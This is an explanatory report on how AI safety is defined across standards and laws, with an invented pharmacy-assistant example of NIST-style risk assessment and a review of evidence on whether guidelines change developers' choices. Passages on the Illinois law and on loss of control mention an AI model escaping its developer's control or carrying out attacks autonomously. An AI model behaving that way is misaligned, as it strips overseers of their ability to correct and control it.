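The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by an international group of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, divides the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Malicious use includes cyberattacks and help with biological weapons. Malfunctions include unreliable answers and loss of control. Systemic risks include effects on jobs and on people's ability to make their own decisions.

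The 2025 edition already included malicious use in safety. Its definition covers preventing AI from "being used for nefarious purposes", as Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025) point out in *AI Safety vs. AI Security*. By this definition, a robot that explains to a visitor how to poison its owner has a safety problem, even if the model and its filters work exactly as designed. The experts summarise evidence for governments and don't set a level of tolerable risk.

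### Safety, security and misuse

Engineers often distinguish safety from security by the direction of the harm. Electropedia, for example, defines safety as freedom from unacceptable risk that equipment poses "to the outside". It is a safety failure if a robot drops a patient, but a security failure if a rival company copies the robot's software.

Lin and colleagues distinguish the two by intent instead. In their example, Alice sends Bob a message over a noisy line. To catch accidental errors, she can attach a checksum, a short number that Bob recalculates from the message he receives. A checksum does not protect against Eve, who changes the message on purpose and calculates a new number to match. To catch Eve's changes, Alice needs a code that depends on a secret key. Engineers therefore need different tools for accidents and attacks, even when the damage to the message is the same.

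An attack can cause a safety failure, as when a car is hijacked. Lin and colleagues add that safety measures can weaken security, because publishing how a model works helps users find its faults but also helps attackers.

Misuse is difficult to classify because the system harms the outside world, as in safety, but somebody intends the harm, as in security. Lin and colleagues place misuse partly in both fields. They call it a security failure if a visitor tricks the robot into ignoring its filters and explaining how to make poison. But they define AI security as resilience to attacks on a system's data, algorithms or operations, and there is no such attack if the robot has no filters and the visitor simply asks. The visitor gets the same recipe in both cases, so whether the misuse counts as a security failure seems to depend on whether the maker installed a filter.

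In February 2025, the UK government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The government said the institute would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, including chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech.

Here "security" mainly meant protecting the country and its people, rather than computer systems. Under the new name, weapons misuse was classed as a security problem instead of a safety problem, though the risk itself was the same. The technology secretary, Peter Kyle, said the institute's work wouldn't change. The institute has continued to study loss of control, which Lin and colleagues would classify as a safety problem unless somebody caused it on purpose.

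### Why the definitions differ

To decide whether a company may sell a product, a regulator needs a list of harms and a way to tell whether the remaining risk is low enough. Guide 51 gives standards committees both. The EU also had to deal with programs that help employers, banks and public authorities make decisions about people. With these programs, a wrongly refused job or loan is a more typical danger than an injury, which helps explain why the EU AI Act also covers fundamental rights.

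Governments concerned with national security give more weight to harm to the state or to society as a whole. Khlaaf and Myers West trace this difference to Starr, who distinguished between individual and societal ways of valuing risk. On the individual view, one person disabled for a year is a greater loss than 365 people each disabled for a day. Starr thought autocratic governments and military organisations relied too heavily on the societal view, while democracies used both.

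Khlaaf and Myers West also argue that talk of an AI arms race has let AI companies and their allies decide how much risk the public should bear. Starr believed that in a democracy, experts should measure risks and leave that decision to others. Khlaaf and Myers West's concern is reasonable where a company chooses its own risk threshold for a military system. But manufacturers of civilian products have long assessed their own risks under Guide 51, and an AI company has to use some threshold until a government sets one. The company could at least publish its threshold and the reasons for it.

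*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Singapore AI Safety Institute, 2026) treats safety broadly, including system evaluations, effects on society, loss of control and methods for checking that a system works as specified. This breadth does little damage in a research agenda, which lists problems to study rather than requirements to meet. A law that defined safety this broadly would leave companies unsure what they had to do.

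National priorities also make a shared definition harder to reach. The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* describes global AI safety governance as increasingly fragmented, partly because countries differ in their priorities and their capacity to govern. More careful translation would clear up some confusion over *ānquán*, but it wouldn't settle whether criticism of a government is a safety risk.

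### One developer, several definitions

If the robot's maker wants to sell it in the United States, the EU, Japan and China, much of the work will count in all four. For example, tests of how often the arm drops people and records of who uses the robot and what has gone wrong are useful under all of these definitions.

The maker can't reuse its conclusions so easily. A low rate of falls could support a claim of tolerable risk under Guide 51, but the maker would need other evidence to answer the Japanese institute's questions about accents and privacy. A conversation model that passes the Chinese 90% test could still breach someone's rights in Europe. It would help the maker to keep a single list of hazards and record each one's threshold in each market.

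Some requirements are hard to satisfy together. The Chinese standard calls for continuous monitoring of what users type or say to a model, to catch malicious inputs. If a robot did this in a bedroom, it would worry an evaluator in Japan or a data-protection authority in Europe. The maker might analyse speech inside the robot and send out only warnings of an attack, if regulators accepted this. Compromise is harder on political questions, and the maker may have to train or filter the Chinese version separately.

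The word "safe" on the robot's box would mean little to buyers in any of these markets. The maker could instead state the maximum weight the robot can lift and how often its emergency stop failed in tests. The table compares the definitions.

| Document | What it protects | Source of danger | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST AI RMF | Life, health, property, the environment | The system, under defined conditions | None of these "endangered"; no figure |
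| ISO/IEC Guide 51 | People's health, property, the environment | A product's hazards, in intended use and foreseeable misuse | Risk that society tolerates in the context |
| IEC 61508 (functional safety) | People and the environment around the equipment | Failure of a control or protective function | A maximum failure rate for each of four levels |
| EU AI Act | Health, safety and fundamental rights, including democracy, the rule of law and the environment | Harmful effects of AI systems | Some practices banned; "acceptable" remaining risk for high-risk systems |
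| Japan AI Safety Institute's guide | People and society, including fairness and privacy | Faulty or harmful output, misuse, attacks | No common pass mark |
| China's Framework 2.0 | People, society, the state and human control of AI | Flaws in the technology, its applications and their wider effects | Five grades of risk, for each sector to adapt |
| Standardization Administration of China's generative AI standard | Political and social order, individuals, businesses | Training data and generated content | At least 90% of sampled outputs acceptable; at most 5% bad content in a data source |
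| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | People and society | Malicious use, malfunctions, systemic effects | None |

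## How do the guidelines shape design and deployment decisions?

Companies that accept one of these definitions still have to decide whether to build a particular system, how to limit the harm it could do, and whether to release it. NIST groups these decisions under four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. *AI RMF Core* (2023) divides the functions into 72 subcategories, each a short description of something an organisation should have in place. Companies can select the subcategories they need and carry out the functions in almost any order, though most would begin with govern and then map.

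We can follow the functions through an invented example, with invented figures. A pharmacy chain wants an assistant on its website to answer customers' questions about medicines. It would buy access to a general-purpose language model from a supplier and build the assistant around it.

### Govern: who is responsible

Govern concerns the whole organisation. NIST wants executive leadership to take responsibility for decisions about the risks of developing and deploying AI. At the pharmacy chain, the chief executive would therefore be responsible for the assistant even if she never sees its code. She can delegate the work, but the chain has to write down who does what and train those people.

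The chain also needs a plan for failures in systems it buys. If the supplier replaces the language model with a newer version overnight, someone at the chain must find out and have the authority to take the assistant offline.

### Map: whether to start

In NIST's map function, the project team records what the assistant is for, who will use it, where, and what could go wrong. NIST also asks teams to anticipate uses beyond the intended one. The team building the pharmacy assistant should expect questions about children's doses and medicine for dogs.

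The team also documents how much risk the organisation will tolerate. Suppose the chain settles on one harmful event every ten years, across all its customers, from wrong answers about doses. Writing this limit down before testing begins helps, because a manager who later wants to loosen it will have to change a dated document. NIST doesn't forbid such a change, so only the chain's own leaders or a regulator can hold the chain to the original limit.

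The next step is to set the system requirements. NIST gives the example "the system shall respect the privacy of its users", which is hard to test. ISO/IEC advise drafters of standards to express safety requirements as verifiable performance, such as the distance within which a machine travelling at 20 km/h must stop. The pharmacy team could require the assistant to refer the customer to a pharmacist in at least 99 of 100 test questions about overdoses, which a tester could check, unlike a requirement to "handle overdoses responsibly".

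After mapping the risks, the organisation makes an initial "go/no-go decision" about whether to design, develop or deploy the system. NIST doesn't name who makes this decision, but the framework's govern function makes executives responsible for it. NIST also tells organisations to consider workable alternatives that don't use AI. A searchable collection of official medicine leaflets would do much of the assistant's job and couldn't invent a dose. Suppose the executives go ahead anyway because customers find the leaflets hard to read.

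### Design: remove the danger first

A design team would benefit from following Guide 51's order of priority, which is to remove dangers through design, then add guards, and then inform users about the remaining risk.

The most dangerous questions concern medicines such as methotrexate, which arthritis patients take weekly and which can kill them if they take it daily. The team could remove this danger by building an assistant that discusses opening hours, stock and delivery but never doses. ISO/IEC put such measures first because protection built into the product is likely to keep working.

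Removing a danger from a language model is harder than removing one from a machine. An engineer who takes the blade off a mower knows the mower can't cut anyone, but a language model that has been instructed not to discuss doses is still able to, and a customer may get it to state one by asking in an unusual way. The team would come closer to what ISO/IEC mean by inherently safe design if the assistant could only choose among answers that pharmacists had written in advance.

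If the chain wants the assistant to discuss doses freely, it needs guards. *Functional Safety and AI technologies* (Egawa and Mariani, 2022) describes three arrangements from TR 5469, ISO/IEC's technical report on AI and functional safety. The pharmacy examples are again invented.

- A back-up that doesn't use AI takes over when something detects unsafe conditions. The website could replace a suspicious answer with the official leaflet.
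- A supervisor keeps the AI within fixed limits. A simple program could compare every dose in an answer with a table of maximum doses and block anything higher.
- Several AI models do the same job, and the system combines their outputs, for example by a vote. The website could show a dose only if three models agreed on it.

Egawa and Mariani recommend the third arrangement for cases where nobody can supply a back-up or set limits. They also recommend diversity, such as separate teams, different training data and different hardware, because three copies of one model would tend to make the same mistakes.

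The table of maximum doses looks like the best safeguard here, since pharmacists can check every line of it. It would still miss some errors, though. A single methotrexate tablet may be well below the maximum but dangerous if taken every day, so the program would also have to check how often the assistant tells people to take a medicine.

Warnings come last, and ISO/IEC say they should describe the hazard, the harm it can do, and what happens if the reader ignores the warning. "This assistant may make mistakes" does none of these well. The assistant could instead tell a customer that taking methotrexate daily can be fatal and that she should check the label. ISO/IEC also advise against unnecessary information, because it makes people take important warnings less seriously.

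The team should also check whether a protective measure creates a new danger, as Guide 51 advises. A customer who can't find out a dose from the assistant at midnight may guess, or ask a chatbot with no safeguards. This is a reason to include the number of an all-night pharmacist in the refusal.

### Measure: what the tests have to show

Under Measure 2.6, NIST's subcategory on safety, an organisation should regularly evaluate its system for the safety risks found during mapping. Before deployment, the organisation should demonstrate that the system is safe and "can fail safely", especially when a task takes it beyond the limits of its knowledge. The "residual negative risk" should also stay within the organisation's risk tolerance.

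This brings NIST closer to Guide 51 than its definition of safety suggests, because the chain requires comparing the remaining risk with a tolerance. But Measure 2.6 uses the organisation's own tolerance, while Guide 51 refers to the values of society.

NIST wants regular assessments to involve independent assessors or internal experts who weren't front-line developers of the system. At the chain, pharmacists who had no part in building the assistant could write the test questions and mark the answers. The executives would then decide how to act on the results.

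Suppose the assistant has 200,000 conversations a month. The assessors estimate the harm as follows.

| Stage | Assumption | Number a month |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations | | 200,000 |
| Questions about a dangerous dose | 1 in 1,000 conversations | 200 |
| Wrong answers to those questions | 2% | 4 |
| Harmful events | 10% of users act on a wrong answer | 0.4 |

At 0.4 harmful events a month, the chain can expect 4.8 a year, which is 48 times its tolerance. Yet the assistant would do very well on an ordinary accuracy test, because it answers 98% of even the dangerous questions correctly.

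Some of the figures behind this estimate are more certain than others. The chain can count conversations exactly, but it can only estimate the error rate from a test. If the assessors found ten wrong answers in a test of 500, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 3.6%, which would mean roughly 2.4 to 8.6 harmful events a year. The proportion of users who act on a wrong answer is the least certain figure, because the chain can't ethically give customers dangerous advice to see who follows it. NIST tells organisations to document risks that they can't or won't measure, so the chain should document this one.

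Testing could show much more easily that the assistant is too dangerous than that it is safe enough. Without any guard, the assistant would meet the tolerance only if it gave fewer than one wrong answer in 2,400 dangerous questions. The assessors would need about 7,200 correct answers in a row to be 95% confident of that, and the questions would have to resemble the ones customers ask.

Failing safely is a separate requirement. If a customer asks about a medicine that the assistant knows nothing about, it should admit this and send her to a pharmacist. But a language model may not recognise the limits of its knowledge, and it can state a wrong dose as fluently as a correct one. NIST notes in its chapter on trustworthiness that people may have to intervene where an AI system can't detect or correct its own errors.

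### Manage: whether to release it

Under the manage function, someone determines whether the system achieves its purpose and whether deployment should proceed. NIST again doesn't say who, but this is plainly a decision about risk, so it belongs to the executives. They can mitigate, transfer, avoid or accept a serious risk. Insurance would transfer the cost of a lawsuit from the chain to an insurer, but just as many customers would be harmed.

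The executives first try mitigation. Software picks out questions about doses, and a pharmacist reads each answer to them before the customer sees it. Suppose this stops 90% of the harmful events, as it roughly would if the software caught 95% of the dose questions and the pharmacist caught 95% of the wrong answers to those. The chain can then expect 0.48 harmful events a year.

This is a tenfold improvement, but the risk is still nearly five times the tolerance. Under Measure 2.6, the executives shouldn't release the assistant in this form. They could add another check, but it would have to stop about four in five of the harmful events that get past the pharmacist. That is difficult if both checks rely on the same software to pick out the questions, because a question the software missed would reach neither check.

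Otherwise the chain must restrict the function or remove it. The assistant might answer dose questions only for a short list of common medicines with a wide margin between a normal dose and a harmful one, and refer all other dose questions to a pharmacist. The assessors would then repeat the calculation for the restricted version. If the result still exceeded the tolerance, the assistant would have to stop discussing doses. The executives could also raise the tolerance to 0.5 poisoned customers a year, or one every two years, and approve the assistant unchanged, but they would then have to explain why that rate had become acceptable after the tests.

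NIST advises that, after release, organisations take reports from users and make a named person responsible for switching the system off if its performance or outcomes are "inconsistent with intended use". The pharmacist on duty seems a good choice, since she is likely to notice a run of wrong answers before an executive does.

A year without an accident would be weak evidence of safety. If the chain had released the version with 0.48 expected harmful events a year, it would still have had about a 62% chance of a first year without one. ISO/IEC warn drafters that few or no past accidents do not necessarily mean a low risk. The chain would learn more from the wrong answers its pharmacists intercept, because there should be several every month.

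### Numerical failure targets and learned models

Functional safety engineers would recognise the chain's calculation. They estimate the risk without a protective function, compare it with the tolerable risk, and work out how reliable the function must be. IEC (2022) gives the example of equipment that would kill one person about every ten years without such a function. A function that reduces this risk by a factor of 80 lowers the rate to one death in about 800 years, but doesn't make the accident less severe.

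Each of the four safety integrity levels in IEC 61508 covers a range of risk reduction:

| Level | Factor by which the function reduces the risk |
|---|---|
| 1 | More than 10, up to 100 |
| 2 | More than 100, up to 1,000 |
| 3 | More than 1,000, up to 10,000 |
| 4 | More than 10,000, up to 100,000 |

These factors suit functions that rarely have to act. For functions in frequent or continuous use, engineers count dangerous failures per hour. In a table from PR electronics, a supplier of industrial electronics, the limit for level 1, the lowest level, is one failure in 100,000 hours, or about 11 years, and the limit for level 4 is one in 100 million hours. The pharmacist's check would have to act about four times a month, so the hourly limits fit it better. The chain tolerates one harmful event in ten years, which is slightly looser than the level 1 limit. The comparison is rough, because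 the limits apply to failures of a protective function and the chain counts harmed customers, but the chain's target clearly isn't excessively strict.

A language model is hard to fit into this scheme, partly because of how software fails. A valve fails at random as its parts wear out, and engineers know how often this happens from observing thousands of valves. Software fails because it contains mistakes, and a mistake causes the same failure whenever the same conditions arise. The IEC calls these systematic failures and gives their importance as the reason for having integrity levels.

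Khlaaf explains that engineers apply stricter development methods, such as mathematical proof and comprehensive testing, to programs that need a higher integrity level, because they can't establish that level by timing how long a program runs before it breaks. These methods depend on people being able to work out what a program does from its design. People can't do this for a learned model, because its design determines how it learns but not what it will learn. Khlaaf concludes that following the methods in IEC 61508 wouldn't make a learned model's failures unlikely enough.

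The 2% error rate in the pharmacy example shows the difficulty because it is an average over many questions. The assistant might answer every question about paracetamol correctly and get methotrexate wrong nearly every time. If a newspaper article about arthritis then sent thousands of methotrexate patients to the website, the error rate would rise sharply even though nobody had changed the model.

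Functional safety also depends on specifying precisely what the protective function must do. In another of IEC's examples, a valve must open within two seconds when the pressure in a vessel reaches 2.6 bar. A dangerous answer about medicines can't be specified in a comparable sentence, since the right dose can depend on a patient's age, weight, kidneys and other medicines. Poor specification causes failures even in ordinary engineering. In a study of 34 incidents involving control systems, published by the UK's Health and Safety Executive and cited by IEC, it was the primary cause of 44% of the failures.

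TR 5469 covers the same problems. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), an identical Indian edition of the report, lists the lack of a prior specification, limited test coverage and unpredictability among the obstacles to checking AI systems. Its introduction adds that a model that keeps learning in use moves away from the behaviour that engineers tested. Continued learning can also give common cases too much weight at the expense of rare but critical ones. For example, learning from ten thousand questions about hay fever could make the pharmacy assistant worse at answering the few questions where a mistake might kill someone.

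Numerical targets remain useful for the conventional parts of the system. Engineers could test the table of maximum doses against every medicine the chain sells and justify a claim about its reliability. This is a good reason to rely on the table rather than the model wherever possible. ISO and IEC are preparing a fuller specification on AI and functional safety, TS 22440. According to ISO/IEC, Part 3, which gives examples of application, was a committee draft when its comment period closed on 11 April 2026.

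### General-purpose models and the operational design domain

The pharmacy chain can at least say what its assistant is for, but the supplier of the underlying language model can't, because other customers use the model to write software, mark homework and draft contracts. The supplier can't test every permitted use, but if it lists only a few among NIST's "defined conditions", its claim of safety covers little of what people do with the model.

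Khlaaf proposes to solve this with an operational design domain, an idea from self-driving cars. It is a description of the specific operating conditions for which a system is designed to behave properly. A car's domain might be motorways in clear weather, and evidence that the car is safe there doesn't support a claim about city streets or snow. Khlaaf extends the idea to AI in general by describing a domain under five headings:

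- the application, such as health, law or finance;
- the people involved, including users, those who label training data, and those whom the system makes decisions about;
- the vector, meaning the part of the system through which harm could arise, such as its training data or its interface;
- protected characteristics, such as race, age and disability;
- the organisation's assets, such as data, equipment and money.

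Assessors choose an application and then look for hazards that arise from combinations of the other headings. They rate each hazard by severity and probability, propose ways to reduce it, and rate it again, repeating the process until no undesirable risk remains. One of Khlaaf's examples is a program that checks photographs for skin cancer but was trained on too few pictures of darker skin. The trigger is a patient with darker skin, and the effect is a missed cancer. Khlaaf rates the hazard as critical and probable, the second-highest grade on both scales.

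The pharmacy assistant's domain might cover adults who ask in English, through the chain's website, about their own use of medicines that the chain sells without a prescription. A pharmacist would also have to be on duty. Questions about methotrexate, which needs a prescription in most countries, would fall outside the domain, as would a parent's questions about a child. The assistant should pass these on. An auditor could check each of these conditions, which makes them much more useful than an undefined promise that the assistant is safe.

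The proposal also makes the work manageable. Khlaaf's basic list has 17 applications, eight groups of people and 19 protected characteristics, which make 2,584 combinations even before an assessor considers vectors and assets. Choosing health as the application reduces these to 152. A company that buys a model, such as the pharmacy chain, can narrow the list this way even if it didn't help develop the model.

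One objection is that no such description can contain open-ended uses, because writing down a domain doesn't keep anyone inside it. The makers of a self-driving car can use a map to restrict self-driving to motorways, but the pharmacy would need software to recognise that a customer was asking on behalf of a child, whom she may not mention. A company could also define the domain narrowly and disown whatever happens outside it, but not if it follows Guide 51 on foreseeable misuse. Parents will certainly ask about children, so the chain can't avoid responsibility for that risk by writing "adults only".

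The objection is harder to answer for a general chatbot marketed as a tool people can ask anything. Khlaaf accepts that such a chatbot has too many applications for its risks to be evaluated as a whole, and calls for a separate assessment of each intended use. She compares this with aviation, where regulators certify a particular aircraft design against particular requirements, not a generic vehicle. On this view, evaluators do not need to test a general model on every conceivable task first.

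The comparison works well for the pharmacy chain, which has one intended use, but less well for the chatbot's developer. Unlike aircraft makers, who don't sell generic vehicles to the public, AI developers sell general-purpose chatbots, and a person who asks one about methotrexate can suffer the same harm as a pharmacy customer. A developer who took Khlaaf's advice literally would have to stop offering the chatbot for general use, or at least for uses nobody had assessed. That may be right for some dangerous subjects, but few companies would accept it for all of them. A more practical course would be to assess the most common and most dangerous uses, block those that exceed the tolerance, and watch for new ones.

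The proposal also doesn't explain how to estimate the likelihood of a hazard. Khlaaf puts this outside the paper's scope and describes the probability of failure in AI systems as an open problem. Assessors can therefore use an operational design domain to decide where to look for hazards, but they still have to get figures like the pharmacy's 2% and 10% from somewhere else.

### NIST's 2026 work on evaluation and critical infrastructure

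NIST has begun to address how organisations might get such figures. Its *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) invited comments in August on a draft method for building evaluations. TEVV stands for test, evaluation, verification and validation. The method is meant for many kinds of AI, including language models and agents (systems that carry out tasks with some independence). The comment period ended on 6 October.

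The draft contains no standard set of tests that every system must pass, according to Marks (2026), in *NIST Is Offering a New AI Evaluation Framework, Not Another Compliance Checklist*. Organisations go through four stages:

1. articulate and organise: state what they want to find out;
2. define and construct: choose what to measure and how;
3. apply and measure: run the tests;
4. synthesise and interrogate: work out what the results mean for their decision.

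Like Khlaaf, NIST starts from a particular organisation and its purposes. This helps the pharmacy chain more than the model's supplier. The supplier may report that its model scores 95% on a medical examination, but the chain needs to know how the assistant answers worried customers who misspell the names of their tablets. Marks, a consultant on risk and compliance, thinks buyers should ask such a supplier what it was trying to learn, why it chose those measurements, what assumptions affected the results, and what it didn't test.

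The draft also warns about Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure can stop being a good one once people make it a target. If the chain rewarded its developers for a low error rate on the same 500 questions, they would soon have an assistant that did well on those questions but not necessarily on others. Marks reports that NIST recommends combining several kinds of evaluation and testing in real conditions. This is sound advice, but two companies could follow it and still evaluate similar products in ways that nobody can compare.

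*Concept Note* (Sheh and Stanley, 2026) outlines NIST's plan for a version of its framework for critical infrastructure, such as power and water supplies. Operators there have strict requirements, including deterministic behaviour, where the same input always produces the same result. They also need systems that fail safely and "degrade gracefully", losing performance gradually and alerting a human supervisor instead of stopping without warning. Many language models would not meet the requirement for deterministic behaviour, because developers usually let them vary their answers. One of the note's examples suggests a way around this by pairing autonomous robots with deterministic controllers that take over in a failure.

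In another of the note's examples, programs monitor a plant, and operators would watch for changes in the environment "outside verified regions of validity". A verified region is stricter than an operational design domain, which describes the conditions a system was designed for, because it includes only conditions in which somebody has checked that the system works. An operator who notices that the plant has left that region can switch to manual control before anything goes wrong.

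The pharmacy chain could copy this with a list of the medicines on which it has tested the assistant. The assistant would refer all questions about a new medicine to a pharmacist until the assessors had tested the assistant on that medicine and added it to the list. The supplier of the underlying model would find it much harder to draw up such a list, because the list would have to cover law, software, homework and everything else its customers ask about.

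## Is there evidence that guidelines change what developers do?

A guideline makes people safer only if organisations adopt it, make different decisions because of it, and do less harm as a result. The pharmacy chain, for example, might never read NIST's framework, might write all the recommended documents but release the same assistant it would have released without them, or might add a safeguard that catches very few dangerous answers.

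### How many organisations use the guidelines

The share of AI developers that follow the NIST AI RMF is uncertain, because organisations don't have to tell NIST they use it. They can also pick the parts they like, which makes it hard to define a user. A bank that has worked through all 72 subcategories and a start-up that has borrowed a few headings could both truthfully say in a survey that they use the framework. Trade associations have mentioned companies' heavy investment in it, but they were arguing for keeping the framework and didn't count users. A survey would be more useful if companies were asked which subcategories they had carried out and what they had changed as a result.

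Auditors can certify that an organisation meets ISO/IEC 42001, a standard from December 2023, so its use is easier to verify. It sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities and reviews an organisation uses to run its AI work, and lists 38 controls. *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (2026) explains that the standard governs an organisation's processes, while the definition of unacceptable risk has to come from the context, a contract or the law. The pharmacy chain could in principle hold a certificate and still release an assistant that harms several customers a year, if its executives had set a high enough tolerance and documented their decision. Even an exact count of certificates therefore wouldn't show how many companies had made a product safer.

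### An experiment with a code of ethics

In 2018 the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society, updated its code of ethics for the first time since 1992. *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill, 2018) tested whether reading the code affected people's choices. The experiment predates the AI RMF and concerns software ethics in general, but it had a control group.

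The researchers recruited 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers with at least five years' experience. Each participant imagined they had just joined a company as lead developer. The researchers told about half of the participants, chosen at random, that the company's culture was based on the ACM code, and showed them a short version with a link to the full text. They told the rest only that the culture was based on strong ethical standards.

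Everyone then read 11 short scenarios on subjects such as collecting users' data, being honest with customers and reporting problems. For each, they chose one of two actions or said they were unsure. One scenario resembled the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which software made diesel cars run cleanly only when it detected an inspection. The table shows how many participants would have built software to evade a test.

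| Group | Shown the ACM code | Would build the software |
|---|---|---|
| Students | Yes | 5 of 29 (17%) |
| Students | No | 7 of 34 (21%) |
| Professionals | Yes | 21 of 49 (43%) |
| Professionals | No | 21 of 56 (38%) |

McNamara and colleagues found no statistically significant difference in any of the 11 scenarios, for students or professionals. Some participants might have ignored the code, so the researchers checked which students had opened the full text or spent at least 30 seconds on the background page. Excluding the two students who had done neither did not change the result.

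*The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2019) cites the experiment as showing that the effectiveness of such codes is "almost zero", but the data don't support a claim that strong. With groups this small, the professionals' answers in the table are compatible with effects ranging from a fall of about 13 percentage points to a rise of about 24. The control group had also heard that the company valued ethics, so the experiment compared a detailed code with a general appeal, not with no mention of ethics. Participants also reported what they would do, which may differ from what they do at work when a manager is waiting. McNamara and colleagues also cite six studies from other fields in which people made fewer unethical choices when there was a code, and two that found no significant effect.

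Knowing about the real scandal seemed to matter more. Nineteen students mentioned it afterwards, and none of them would have built the software, compared with 12 of the other 44. The researchers couldn't randomly assign students to have read the news, so those who had may already have been more careful. Still, the result somewhat supports NIST's advice to explain risks with evidence from real incidents.

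### Later studies of AI developers

Research on AI developers has mostly used interviews, case studies and surveys. *Ethically Aligned Design of Autonomous Systems* (2019) reported that academic discussion of AI ethics seemed not to have affected the industry. Developers thought ethics important in principle but remote from their work. They thought of harm mainly as physical harm to people and ignored social and emotional effects, so they would probably notice the danger in a warehouse robot sooner than in a companion chatbot. Regulations, however, did force developers to take ethical issues into account.

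Vagueness may be part of the problem. *AI Ethics* (2022) describes interviews with 21 practitioners, who found ethical principles too broad to guide their work. An engineer could make the same complaint about NIST's call for "responsible" design. *On the Efficiency of Ethics as a Governing Tool for Artificial Intelligence* (2022) discusses a case study of three Finnish healthcare start-ups, where developers accepted transparency as an objective but didn't formally pursue it.

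A method with steps may influence developers more than a list of principles. *Implementing AI Ethics in Practice* (Vakkuri and Kemell, 2019) studied developers who used RESOLVEDD, a decision-making procedure from business ethics. The developers showed more responsibility, even though they weren't personally motivated to use the procedure. This is encouraging for the AI RMF, which also gives organisations actions to take, but a greater sense of responsibility doesn't guarantee a safer product.

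In a more recent survey, *An Empirical Study on Decision-Making Aspects in Responsible Software Engineering for AI* (2025), about 30% of respondents said they never worked with experts from fields such as ethics, sociology or law on AI projects, and nearly 4% said they always did. A single survey can't show whether guidelines changed these shares.

All these studies except that survey appeared before NIST published the AI RMF in January 2023. None of them compares teams that follow the framework, or ISO/IEC 42001, with similar teams that don't. They give reasons to doubt that publishing principles is enough, but they don't show whether the newer, more detailed documents work.

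### Whether anyone is safer

None of these studies measured harm either. Simply comparing companies that adopt a guideline with those that don't would mislead, because the adopters may have been more careful to begin with.

Researchers could avoid this problem by recruiting many companies to build the same kind of medicines assistant and randomly assigning some to follow NIST's framework. They could detect a difference sooner, and without letting anyone come to harm, by counting the wrong answers that pharmacists intercept. Until somebody runs such a study, the case for the guidelines rests mainly on the engineering reasons behind them.

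### Legal defences in Texas and Colorado

Companies have a stronger reason to follow a guideline if doing so protects them in court, as it does in Texas. Governor Greg Abbott signed the state's AI law in June 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the privacy association IAPP. The Texas Legislature's *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act* bans developing or deploying an AI system with the intent to discriminate unlawfully, or in a way that intentionally aims to encourage suicide, violence or crime. Only the state's attorney general can sue, and must first give the company 60 days to fix the violation. A violation that can't be fixed carries a penalty of between $80,000 and $200,000.

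A company isn't liable if it discovers the violation itself in one of four ways:

- feedback from a developer, a deployer or someone else;
- testing, including red-team testing, in which testers deliberately try to make the system misbehave;
- following guidelines from state agencies;
- an internal review, if the company also substantially complies with NIST's Generative AI Profile (a companion to the AI RMF) or another recognised framework.

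Following NIST's profile therefore doesn't give a company this defence unless it also finds the violation, and a company that finds the violation through testing can use the defence without following the profile. The defence also fits poorly with the main prohibitions, which concern intent, because a company rarely needs an internal review to learn its own intentions. It might still help an employer whose review uncovers a manager's deliberate discrimination.

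The act refers to the "most recent version" of the profile, so NIST can change the standard for this defence by revising the profile, without a vote by the Texas legislature.

Colorado went further in 2024 but later reversed its decision. Its original AI act would have required companies to run a risk-management programme and take reasonable care to protect people from discrimination by algorithms. The Colorado General Assembly's *Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence* describes a defence for companies that followed a recognised risk-management framework and took specified steps to find and correct violations. The act named the AI RMF and ISO/IEC 42001, according to the insurance publisher IRMI.

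The defence never came into force, because Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement law on 14 May 2026, a few weeks before the original act was due to take effect (Morrison Foerster, 2026). The new law drops both the risk-management duty and the defence, according to Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation*. Any company that had been preparing to follow the AI RMF in order to use the defence lost that reason to continue.

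Colorado law still makes some of what NIST recommends a direct duty. Under the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), from 1 January 2027, developers of systems that materially influence decisions about jobs, loans, housing and similar matters must tell deployers what the system is for, its known limitations and how to use it appropriately. The law also requires deployers to notify the people affected and, where commercially reasonable, offer human review of an adverse decision. In May 2026, Davis Wright Tremaine warned in *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) that a pending legal challenge by the AI developer x.AI could delay the start.

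### Audits, contracts and insurance

Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) on 6 July 2026, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The law requires large developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models, to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. These risks include mass casualties or major property damage caused by weapons that a model helped to make, attacks it carried out autonomously, or its escape from the developer's control.

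From 1 January 2028, developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also pay for a yearly audit by an independent third party. The law firm Latham & Watkins (2026) finds no equivalent requirement in California's or New York's laws. The state attorney general can seek fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A $1 million fine is less than 0.2% of annual revenue for any company subject to the audit, so a public finding that the company broke its own rules may worry it more.

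The auditors will check whether each company complied with its own framework, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026). A company can't leave out whole subjects, because the act requires every framework to cover risk assessment, mitigations, cybersecurity, internal governance and several other matters (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026). But a company with modest commitments could pass more easily than one with demanding ones. The audits should therefore provide better evidence of whether developers keep their commitments than of whether those commitments are enough.

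Buyers can push suppliers to follow guidelines without any new law, as a bank does when it writes the Treasury's AI controls into a supplier's contract. A hospital could likewise refuse to buy from companies without an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. Suppliers would then have a strong reason to get certified, but the hospital would still have to test the product itself.

An insurer could offer certified companies lower premiums, but it would first want to know whether those companies cost less in claims. Its records might then supply some of the missing evidence on harm.

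### Anthropic's change of policy

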